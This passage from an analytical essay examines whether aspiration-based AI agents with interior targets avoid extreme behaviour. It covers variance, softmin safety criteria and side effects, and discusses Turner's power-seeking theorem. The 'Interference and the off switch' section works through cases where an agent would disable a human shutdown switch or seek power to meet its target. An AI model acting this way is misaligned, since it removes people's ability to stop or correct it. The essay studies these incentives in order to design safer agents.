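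However, the diagnosis doesn't explain why the agent harvests six apples at once. Adding up the aspiration penalty over the week leads to the same plan of 6, 6 and 2. This plan leaves eight apples to harvest after one day, two after two days and none from then on. No plan can leave fewer, so its penalty is the lowest possible on every day. The fault is in the penalty itself because, in this example, the target is exactly central when there is nothing left to do, so the agent hurries to finish.

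No fixed weighting of the two penalties produces two apples every day, so the weight would have to change over time. On the first day, harvesting two apples is best when the daily-change penalty has between about 0.13 and 0.23 times the weight of the aspiration penalty. By the fourth day of the even plan, that ratio must be at least 0.24 for two apples to remain best.

A weight of 1/n does, where n is the number of days left after today. If E is the current target, the weighted sum is then proportional to

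a² + (E − a)²/n.

This is today's squared change plus the squared changes of the remaining days if the agent spreads the remaining change evenly over them. The agent still evaluates one action at a time, but the formula now accounts for the change it leaves for later.

### Drift to the boundary

The procrastinating agent ends up at the edge of its feasible range because the range shrinks as time runs out, here by six apples at each end every day. The table shows the target's relative position each morning under three plans.

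| Day | 6, 6, 2, then nothing | Four idle days, then 2, 6, 6 | 2 every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 61% | 69% | 67% |
| 3 | 53% | 73% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 79% | 67% |
| 5 | 50% | 89% | 67% |
| 6 | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| 7 | 50% | 100% | 67% |

The same thing happens in any episode of limited length. At the end, the only feasible future Total is zero, so a target that stays fixed while the agent idles must eventually meet the boundary, unless idling alone would have reached the target. Chance can widen the feasible range for a while, as when the shopping robot reaches the market, but the width averaged over the possible outcomes never grows. Making the target an interval only postpones the problem. An agent with a target of 12 to 16 apples for the week could still idle for five days and then harvest six apples on each of the last two.

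With several metrics, the agent usually meets a face of the region before it meets a corner. Suppose it can change each of two metrics by up to 1 per step and has ten steps to reach (6,2). After four idle steps, it must raise the first metric by 1 at every remaining step, but it can still choose when to raise the second. If it doesn't start raising the second until two steps are left, it is in a corner and must raise both metrics by 1 at each step.

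The team also considered a one-step criterion meant to keep the variance low by penalizing actions whose target is far from the current one, but this doesn't prevent drift either. On the first day of the harvest, all 13 actions have a penalty of zero, and the agent can harvest or eat as it likes as long as 14 remains within reach. It may therefore have to harvest or eat six apples a day at the end.

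The same problem arises in control systems that must reach a target on time. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) simulates a rocket that must reach a landing pad within one second, and computes the set of states from which it can still do so. The simplest controller doesn't intervene inside this set and takes over only at the edge, where it uses maximum thrust. The paper's remedy is to limit how fast the rocket may approach the edge, with a stricter limit the closer it gets. If the limit is very strict, the rocket flies almost as if it were always at the edge, while a very loose limit again delays corrections until the last moment. The combined penalty for thrust and distance from the pad was lowest between these extremes.

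A similar limit helps the procrastinating harvester. Its target starts 28 apples below the top of the range. Idling for a day reduces this gap by six apples, while harvesting six leaves it unchanged. Suppose the agent still harvests as little as it can, but may reduce the gap by at most 30 percent on each of the first six days. It then harvests 0, 0, 2, 3, 4 and 4 apples on those days, and 1 on the last day.

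An agent that acts at intervals also has to look beyond its current position. On the morning of the fifth day, after four idle days, the target of 14 is still inside the range from −18 to 18. After one more idle day, it would be outside the range from −12 to 12. In *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, Borquez (2026) therefore has the controller intervene as soon as any control or disturbance could carry the system over the edge within one step. In the SatisfIA algorithm, clipping prevents the agent from crossing the edge, but the agent still has two days of six apples.

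### Farsighted criteria and their cost

The team proposes replacing the one-step penalties with criteria that account for the rest of the episode, such as the variance of the Total, the disordering potential, and the expected distance between the first and final states.

To get the variance of the Total, Dima and colleagues first compute its expected square, working backwards from the end of the episode. At each step they add the squared change, twice the product of the change and the expected future Total, and the expected square of the future Total. Because the agent's later actions depend on its aspiration as well as on the state, the agent can't store just one value per state before the episode starts.

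Finding the policy with the lowest variance is harder than evaluating a given policy. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) proved that even deciding whether any policy has zero variance is NP-hard. In their construction, half the time the episode ends immediately with a Total of zero. Otherwise the agent goes through a list of whole numbers and must add or subtract each one. The variance is zero only if the agent can split the list into two groups with the same sum, and nobody knows a fast general method for that when the numbers are large. They also point out that an agent trying to keep variance low may deliberately seek losses after a windfall.

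The usual backward calculation fails for variance because the best action depends on what the agent has already collected. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) studies agents that want a high mean and a low variance. Its algorithm adds the rewards collected so far to the state, starts with a guess for the mean, computes the best policy for that guess, and then updates the guess. This is guaranteed to find a local optimum, but not necessarily the global one. In the paper's experiments, it found the global optimum for investment portfolios and queues, but only local optima for inventory management.

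An agent with an exact target has an easier problem because its task already fixes the mean of the Total, so it only has to minimize the expected square of the Total. That expected square is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each of the enlarged states. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use this linearity in algorithms whose running time grows with the size of the numbers involved. The running time is manageable for the harvest because the running Total has at most 85 possible values.

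**Disordering potential.** This criterion, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make events, is much cheaper. Let H(s) be its value in state s and H(s,a) its value after action a. Then

H(s) = log Σₐ exp H(s,a),

where H(s,a) is the average over the possible successors s′ of −log P(s′|s,a) + H(s′). The agent can compute all these values in a single backward pass before the episode starts, because they depend on the environment and not on the aspiration or the policy. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) obtains the policy with the greatest entropy from equations of the same kind. It also concludes that an agent that has to learn its environment needs far fewer trial runs because of the entropy term.

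The expected distance between the first and final states is a rough measure of how much the agent has changed the world. Like variance, it depends on the agent's later actions. The designers also have to choose a distance measure, which may be hard if the states describe more than a simple quantity, such as a stock of apples.

None of these three criteria would lead the harvester to pick two apples a day. Every plan that reaches 14 with certainty has zero variance and ends 14 apples from where it started. The disordering potential after the first day is 22.2 bits whatever the harvester does, since it always has six more choices among 13 actions.

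Dima and colleagues suggest another criterion for telling the plans apart: divergence from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks. It compares the probabilities of the agent's actions with those under the default policy and adds up the differences over the episode. This calculation also requires the agent's later policy. The probability of the present action isn't known yet either, so they use a rough estimate, such as one divided by the number of candidate actions.

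If people's daily changes follow a bell curve around zero, the divergence of a plan without randomization grows with the sum of its squared changes. That sum is 28 for two apples a day and 76 for each of the two plans with sixes, so the agent would choose two a day. But if people usually pick as much as they can and then rest, the agent would choose 6, 6 and 2 by the same criterion.

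## Does an interior target prevent edge instantiation?

The hope behind interior targets rests on a short argument:

1. Edge instantiation happens because an agent optimizes its stated objective.
2. A policy with an interior return vector optimizes no weighted sum of the metrics.
3. An agent with an interior target therefore does not edge-instantiate.

The premise about weighted sums is true, because from an interior point the agent could still move a little in every direction. But the conclusion follows only if optimizing the stated objective is the only cause of edge instantiation, and Yudkowsky denies this. If any stage of an agent's reasoning ranks plans and picks from the highest-ranked ones, the result can be extreme, whatever the ranking is based on. Yudkowsky also finds it unclear how to make an instruction like "don't try so hard" apply to every part of an agent and to every helper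 it builds.

The argument also equates the stated objective with a weighted sum. In the five-action example, the middle action does not maximize any weighted sum of the two metrics, but it minimizes the expected squared distance from (3,3). That action is not extreme, so an agent can optimize something without doing harm. It is an open question whether an agent with a moderate average can still act in an extreme way.

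### Lotteries over extremes

The SatisfIA team's own "trivial guarantee" lemma provides the simplest counterexample. It uses the lottery from the shopping example. The agent maximizes return throughout the episode with a probability equal to the target's relative position in the feasible range, and otherwise minimizes return throughout.

The team applies this to an agent tasked with restoring the pre-industrial climate, using global mean temperature as the metric. Such an agent might randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. Suppose that minimizing the temperature cools the Earth by 10 degrees, maximizing it warms the Earth by 20, and the task is to cool it by one degree. The agent then maximizes with probability 0.3 and minimizes with probability 0.7. The average change is −1 degree, well inside the range, but both outcomes are catastrophes.

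In the five-action example, the expected squared deviation from (3,3) is 18 for a random draw from the four corners and 0 for the middle action.

The agent could also draw again at every step, taking the highest-value action with some fixed probability and the lowest-value action otherwise. The expected Total changes continuously with this probability, so some probability makes it equal the target. The apple harvester with a target of 14 would harvest six apples a day with probability 2/3 and eat six with probability 1/3. Its Total would have a standard deviation of 15 apples, compared with 40 if it drew once for the whole week. But the SatisfIA team points out that the agent would then take an extreme action at every step.

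The team rejects both procedures, but its own algorithm comes close to the first when clipping changes the targets of both candidate actions. The agent then has to minimize after one action and maximize after the other.

Designers can rule out the worst lotteries by limiting the variance. In the five-action example, they could add the squared deviation from (3,3) as a third metric. If its expected value must not exceed 4, the agent can give the corners a combined probability of at most 4/18, or about 22 percent. An interior target for this new metric would be a mistake, because the ideal value, zero, is at a vertex of the enlarged region. Requiring an expected value of exactly 2, for example, would force the agent to take a corner one time in nine.

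A limit on variance gives weak protection against rare disasters. By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity with standard deviation σ is at least r away from its mean with probability at most σ²/r². In the climate example, the ice age is nine degrees below the target, so a standard deviation of one degree still allows it a probability of up to about 1 percent. To lower the bound to one in a million, the designers would have to require a standard deviation below 0.01 degrees, which natural variation alone would exceed.

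Another remedy is to use moderate reference policies. If one cools the Earth by two degrees and the other warms it by one, a lottery between them can only produce those two results. The guarantee then covers only targets between −2 and 1 degrees. Someone also has to find policies that are moderate in other respects, because a policy might achieve two degrees of cooling by shutting down every power plant.

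### Judging outcomes instead of averages

Designers can also judge each outcome rather than the average. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents on several rewards at once, have studied this choice in detail. Let u be a function that assigns a utility to any vector of returns, and let τ be the Total. There are two ways to evaluate a policy:

- The scalarized expected return is u(E[τ]). One first averages the Total over episodes and then computes the utility of the average.
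- The expected scalarized return is E[u(τ)]. One first computes the utility of each episode's Total and then averages the utilities.

The two are equal if u is a weighted sum, as *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes, but otherwise they can rank policies in opposite ways. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy's average return is 1.5 times another's on both objectives, but its utility is zero in every episode. This can happen if utility is the product of the two returns. A policy that yields (3,0) or (0,3) with equal probability has an average return of (1.5, 1.5), whose product is 2.25, while a policy that always yields (1,1) has a product of 1. But the first policy's utility is zero in every episode because one of its two returns is always zero.

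An aspiration fits this scheme if u is 1 inside the aspiration set and 0 outside. The scalarized expected return is then 1 if the average Total is acceptable and 0 otherwise. The guarantee of Dima and colleagues covers only this criterion. The expected scalarized return is the probability that the actual Total is acceptable. If the aspiration set in the five-action example is the central square from 2 to 4, the random draw from the corners scores 1 on the first criterion and 0 on the second, while the middle action scores 1 on both.

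The appropriate criterion depends on how people use the policy, according to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021). Averages are suitable when the same user runs the policy many times and the returns add up. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives medical treatment as a case where averages are unsuitable, because each patient cares about their own cure and side effects rather than the average patient's.

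The SatisfIA team's main example is a repeated task. A household eats 21 apples a week and wants five in reserve, so each week it sends a robot to buy 26 minus the number in stock. If the robot brings six too many one week, the next target is six lower. A target in expectation works well here as long as the number of apples it brings doesn't vary too much. It works badly for controlling the climate, because a later attempt can't make up for causing an ice age.

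Dima and colleagues' framework can accommodate the stricter criterion. The designers add a metric that increases by one if the Total ends up in the acceptable set, and require its expected value to be at least, say, 0.95. The agent must track its running Total to plan for this, and chance may make the requirement impossible to meet. The SatisfIA team also mentions goals that constrain the whole distribution of outcomes. In its example, the household wants 26 apples in stock on average, with a standard deviation of at most 3 and a 5 percent quantile of at least 10, and it requires the 5 percent quantile of the number of surviving humans to be at least eight billion. The last condition is partly a joke, but nobody would think to mention human survival when specifying a task about buying apples, because the two normally have nothing to do with each other.

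### Side effects that no metric records

Suppose we add a sixth action to the five-action example, which also has Total (3,3) but poisons a river. Neither metric measures harm to the river, so the feasible region stays the same. An agent that takes this action hits the center of the region with zero variance. It passes every test in the previous two sections, and its aspiration gives it no reason to prefer the clean middle action.

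This is not edge instantiation, because the agent is indifferent to the river, whereas a maximizer floods a workshop because flooding scores higher. If objectives compete for resources as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a maximizer takes everything it can from the unlisted attributes, while an agent with an interior target can leave them alone. But indifference is safe only if harmful options are rare. An agent that chooses evenly between the two middle actions poisons the river half the time. If 99 ways to reach (3,3) poison it and one doesn't, an even choice poisons it 99 percent of the time. Heitzig accepts this point in a forum discussion of the project, where it is one of two reasons given for not choosing acceptable policies uniformly at random. The other is that searching the space of whole policies may take too long.

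If the designers know about the river, they can add pollution as a third metric. The feasible region is then a pyramid, with its base in the two original metrics and the sixth action at its apex. The clean middle action is on the boundary because it minimizes pollution, and any interior target would require some pollution. As with the broken vase, the designers should let the aspiration set touch the boundary here.

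Designers who don't know about the river need criteria that detect harm without a list of harms. The SatisfIA team assumes, as a working hypothesis, that such criteria exist. It proposes measuring how much the agent changes its surroundings, how unusual its behavior is, and how drastically it could alter the world, and expects these measures to be useful whatever people's values are. For example, the distance between the first and final states would reflect the dead fish in the river, provided that the state describes them.

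This proviso is a serious limitation. The team assumes that the agent receives a separate world model for each task, possibly much simpler than its general understanding of the world, containing everything relevant to the task. If the model leaves out the river, any criterion calculated from it will score the two middle actions the same. The designers therefore still have to list everything that matters, but in the model rather than in the objective. This may still be progress, because it is easier to predict that an action will kill fish than to decide how many apples a fish is worth.

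### Optimizing among the acceptable policies

Picking the acceptable policy that scores best on a safety criterion brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. The acceptable policies also form a polytope, because an aspiration only adds linear conditions on how often the agent takes each action. Many safety criteria, such as expected energy use and the expected number of broken vases, are linear too. An agent that minimizes one of them therefore ends up at a corner of this smaller polytope, unless several policies tie.

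With the original five actions and an exact target of (3,3), the acceptable policies form a triangle. Its corners are the middle action, a fair coin toss between (0,0) and (6,6), and a fair coin toss between (6,0) and (0,6). Suppose the designers want to save energy. The action (0,0) uses none, (6,6) uses 8 units, and the other three actions use 5 each. The middle action and the toss between (6,0) and (0,6) both use 5 units on average, but the toss between (0,0) and (6,6) uses only 4. An energy-saving agent therefore chooses the toss between (0,0) and (6,6), which never lands near the target, even though the target is at the exact center of the feasible region.

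Minimizing the variance would have selected the middle action, so a corner of the smaller polytope is not necessarily bad. The danger, as with any objective, is that the criterion may omit something. The SatisfIA team warns that even a combination of many safety criteria could be another misspecified objective, and advises against strictly minimizing any of them.

Dima and colleagues instead suggest a softmin rule, which chooses at random but favors actions with low scores. If g₁, g₂, … are the safety criteria, with lower values being safer, the agent picks action a as a candidate with a probability proportional to

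exp(−β(α₁g₁(a) + α₂g₂(a) + …)).

The weights αⱼ set the importance of each criterion, and β sets how strongly the agent favors safe actions. With β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches strict minimization of L, the weighted sum of the criteria. The SatisfIA team suggests choosing β to fix the ratio between the probabilities of the most and least likely actions. Setting β = η/(max L − min L) makes the safest action exp(η) times as likely as the most dangerous one.

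Suppose the clean middle action has L = 0, the one that poisons the river has L = 1, and β = 5. The agent then chooses the clean action at odds of 148 to 1 and poisons the river with a probability of 0.7 percent. However, these odds apply to each harmful action separately, so if there are a thousand ways to poison the river and only one clean action, the agent poisons it with a probability of 87 percent. To get this below 1 percent, the designers have to raise β to about 11.5, which makes the clean action about a hundred thousand times as likely as any single alternative.

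Softmin therefore involves a trade-off. A small β leaves many harmful actions with a large combined probability, while a large β makes the agent almost certain to take an action that the criterion wrongly rates as very safe. Neither setting helps if the criterion doesn't distinguish the harmful action from the harmless one.

The team also describes a filter, which keeps only the actions in, say, the lowest tenth of the range of one criterion, then applies the next criterion to those, and uses softmin only at the end. If the criterion works, the filter removes all thousand harmful actions at once. A third method limits how far a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. With scores L₁, L₂, … between 0 and 1 and weights b₁, b₂, … that sum to one, the combined score is

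1 − (b₁(1 − L₁)^ρ + b₂(1 − L₂)^ρ + …)^(1/ρ).

When ρ = 1, the combined score is the weighted average of the individual scores. As ρ goes to minus infinity, it approaches the lowest individual score. With equal weights, an action with scores 0 and 0.8 ranks above one with scores 0.3 and 0.3 by the average (0.4 against 0.3), but below it by the lowest score (0 against 0.3).

All these methods only choose candidate actions, and the agent may still have to mix its preferred action with a counteracting one. If every counteracting action is harmful, the agent must take a harmful one with some probability, however large β is. A target deep inside the region helps because there are usually more actions on every side of it.

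### Interference and the off switch

A commenter on the SatisfIA team's introductory post argued that the real problem is conflicting goals, not maximization. An AI that wants to make only a few trillion paperclips may still come into deadly conflict with humanity. People who learn of its goal will try to shut it down, so its surest way to make the paperclips may be to take away people's ability to interfere.

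The phrase "most certain" makes this an objection to agents that maximize their chance of success. An agent with a target in expectation has more options. Suppose it can make up to 3 trillion paperclips, but there is a 1/2 probability that people will switch it off before it starts. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected Total can be anything from 0 to 1.5 trillion. If it disables the switch, the range is 0 to 3 trillion. With a target of 1.2 trillion, the agent can leave the switch alone and make 2.4 trillion paperclips if people let it run. To meet a target of 3 trillion, which is on the boundary, it must disable the switch.

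An interior target doesn't always prevent interference, because it can be outside the range that the agent can reach without interfering. For example, a target of 2 trillion is fairly central in the full range, but the agent has to disable the switch with a probability of at least 1/3 to meet it.

Trying to rule out lotteries over extremes makes this worse. Suppose the designers require the actual number of paperclips to be between 1.1 and 1.3 trillion with probability at least 0.95. The agent fails whenever people switch it off, so it has to disable the switch with probability at least 0.9. A tight limit on variance has a similar effect. The designers could avoid this by counting a shutdown as an acceptable outcome, but then the agent could complete its task by provoking one.

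Keeping the aspiration central can also favor interference. The earlier penalty on extreme aspirations, 4(λ − 1/2)², depends on the target's relative position λ in each action's range. The table compares the two actions for a target of 1.2 trillion. The last row is based on an agent that could produce up to 20 bits of disorder if it runs and none if people switch it off.

| | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
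|---|---|---|
| Feasible range (trillions) | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 3 |
| Relative position of the target | 80% | 40% |
| Penalty on extreme aspirations | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Disordering potential (bits) | 11 | 20 |

The penalty favors disabling the switch, because an agent with more control has a wider range, which often puts the target closer to the middle. Disordering potential favors leaving the switch alone, because the chance of a shutdown adds one bit of uncertainty but halves the 20 bits that the agent could cause later. Dima and colleagues describe this criterion as loosely related to power-seeking, and in this case it works as they intend.

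Heitzig concedes much of the objection in a reply to the commenter, describing aspirations as a possibly necessary ingredient of safety, not a complete plan. In Heitzig's view, an AI's goals come from tasks people give it, so a conflict between the AI and humanity is ultimately a conflict between people. Heitzig also thinks the system should reject a task that is likely to interfere with what others want. For the most powerful systems, Heitzig suggests that a human jury should approve each plan, and expects the jury to reject almost every maximization goal. Protection from the paperclip maker would then come from the jury and the rejection of tasks, not from the position of the target.

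### What Turner's theorem covers

Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, claimed more generally in a forum post that every decision procedure based on expected utility, including those that don't maximize, has incentives to seek power. If this is right, moving the target to the interior cannot remove those incentives.

Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying active lets the agent choose between two others. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. In four of them, the outcome worth 10 requires staying active, so a maximizer stays active in two thirds of the cases. The outcome worth 5 also requires staying active in four of the six, so an agent that aims for exactly 5, the middle of the range, stays active just as often as the maximizer.

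*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a general version. The theorem's two main conditions are that the agent's choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, and that the larger set of options, B, contains n copies of the smaller set, A. B contains n copies of A if there are n ways to swap outcomes that each turn A into part of B without changing the set of all options. Under these conditions, for any utility function, the rearrangements of that function that make the agent more likely to choose from B outnumber those that favor A by at least n to one. The theorem covers maximizers, minimizers, satisficers, agents that choose at random but favor options with higher expected utility, and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution.

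In the forum discussion of the SatisfIA project, Heitzig told a commenter who had cited Turner's post that the post seemed to contain no formal proof, and that its counting argument seemed to assume an agent that chooses uniformly at random among policies. The 2022 paper contains a proof that doesn't need this assumption, since a maximizer satisfies the theorem's conditions without choosing at random. The theorem also covers a simple aspiration-based agent that has one metric and considers only expected values. It is stated for a single utility function, but the proof works by swapping outcomes, so the same reasoning applies if each outcome has a vector of metrics.

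When the agent uses safety criteria, Heitzig is still right that the claim does not apply to SatisfIA's algorithms. Two actions with the same expected Total can differ in disordering potential or in their divergence from a default policy. The agent then treats them differently, so its choice no longer depends on expected values alone and the theorem's first condition fails. Turner's post lists a built-in bias of this kind, such as imitating human behavior, as a way to escape the incentives. The theorem therefore gives a reason to use safety criteria without suggesting that they will fail.

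It also matters whether an agent randomizes over actions or over outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player starts in one room of a large temple. An agent that picks a random screen from those it could reach after 1,000 steps, then steers toward it, will almost certainly leave the first room, because far more of those screens are outside the room than inside it. Choosing a random move at each step is different, just as turning a steering wheel at random differs from driving to a random destination. Dima and colleagues' agent is somewhere in between, because it can draw candidate actions at random but also has to steer toward its aspiration.

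In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether such counts predict anything, discussing an earlier theorem by Turner and others about optimal policies. An agent that values being shut down more than anything else will shut itself down, even though most rearrangements of its values would make it stay active. The count matters only if the designers could easily have ended up with one of those rearrangements.

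Thorstad adds a thought experiment called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it over staying in the real world. One could then protect people by telling agents about Dreamland. If this seems absurd because a sophisticated agent would regard all those states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what agents do, and the argument about shutdown loses its force as well.

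This objection is convincing for ordinary tasks, since a household that specifies apples and euros does not draw its metrics at random from all rearrangements of the world's states. It is less convincing if designers have little idea what their metrics reward in unfamiliar situations. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the idea that many goals give agents reason to seek power. The idea is often little use for prediction, because an agent's options often don't differ clearly in how much power they give. Tarsney expects it to be more useful when agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

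An aspiration-based agent with such an opportunity doesn't need to take it if a modest action also meets the target. But in SatisfIA's algorithm, an action that gives the agent great control has a wide range that includes almost any target, so the agent can take it with certainty. A modest action may have a narrow range that excludes the target, so the agent can take it only in combination with something else. Heitzig wants to counter this with criteria that measure the agent's power at each step, for example by how many states it could reach. Counting those states may be too slow in a complex world, so the team has looked for approximations to compute step by step.

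### When the argument holds

The argument for interior targets holds if its premises also cover how the agent reaches its target. First, harmless policies must be able to meet the target, with some room for errors in the agent's model. In the paperclip example, harmless policies produce at most 1.5 trillion paperclips, so designers should set the target well below that, not merely below the 3 trillion the agent could make with the switch disabled. Second, when a single bad outcome would be serious, the instructions must limit the spread of outcomes without making a shutdown by people count as a failure.

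The remaining conditions concern the choice among acceptable policies. The agent's model has to represent the harm, and a safety criterion has to rate every harmful option as worse than some harmless one, by a gap of at least g. Suppose there are at most N harmful options at each of T steps, and the agent can follow the softmin rule without adding counteracting actions. The probability that it ever chooses a harmful option is then at most

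T·N·exp(−βg).

For a hundred steps with a thousand harmful options each and a gap of 1, keeping the chance of any harmful action below 1 percent requires a β of about 16. The safest action is then about ten million times as likely as any given harmful one. At this β, the agent comes close to minimizing the safety criterion, so the criterion has to be reliable near its minimum.
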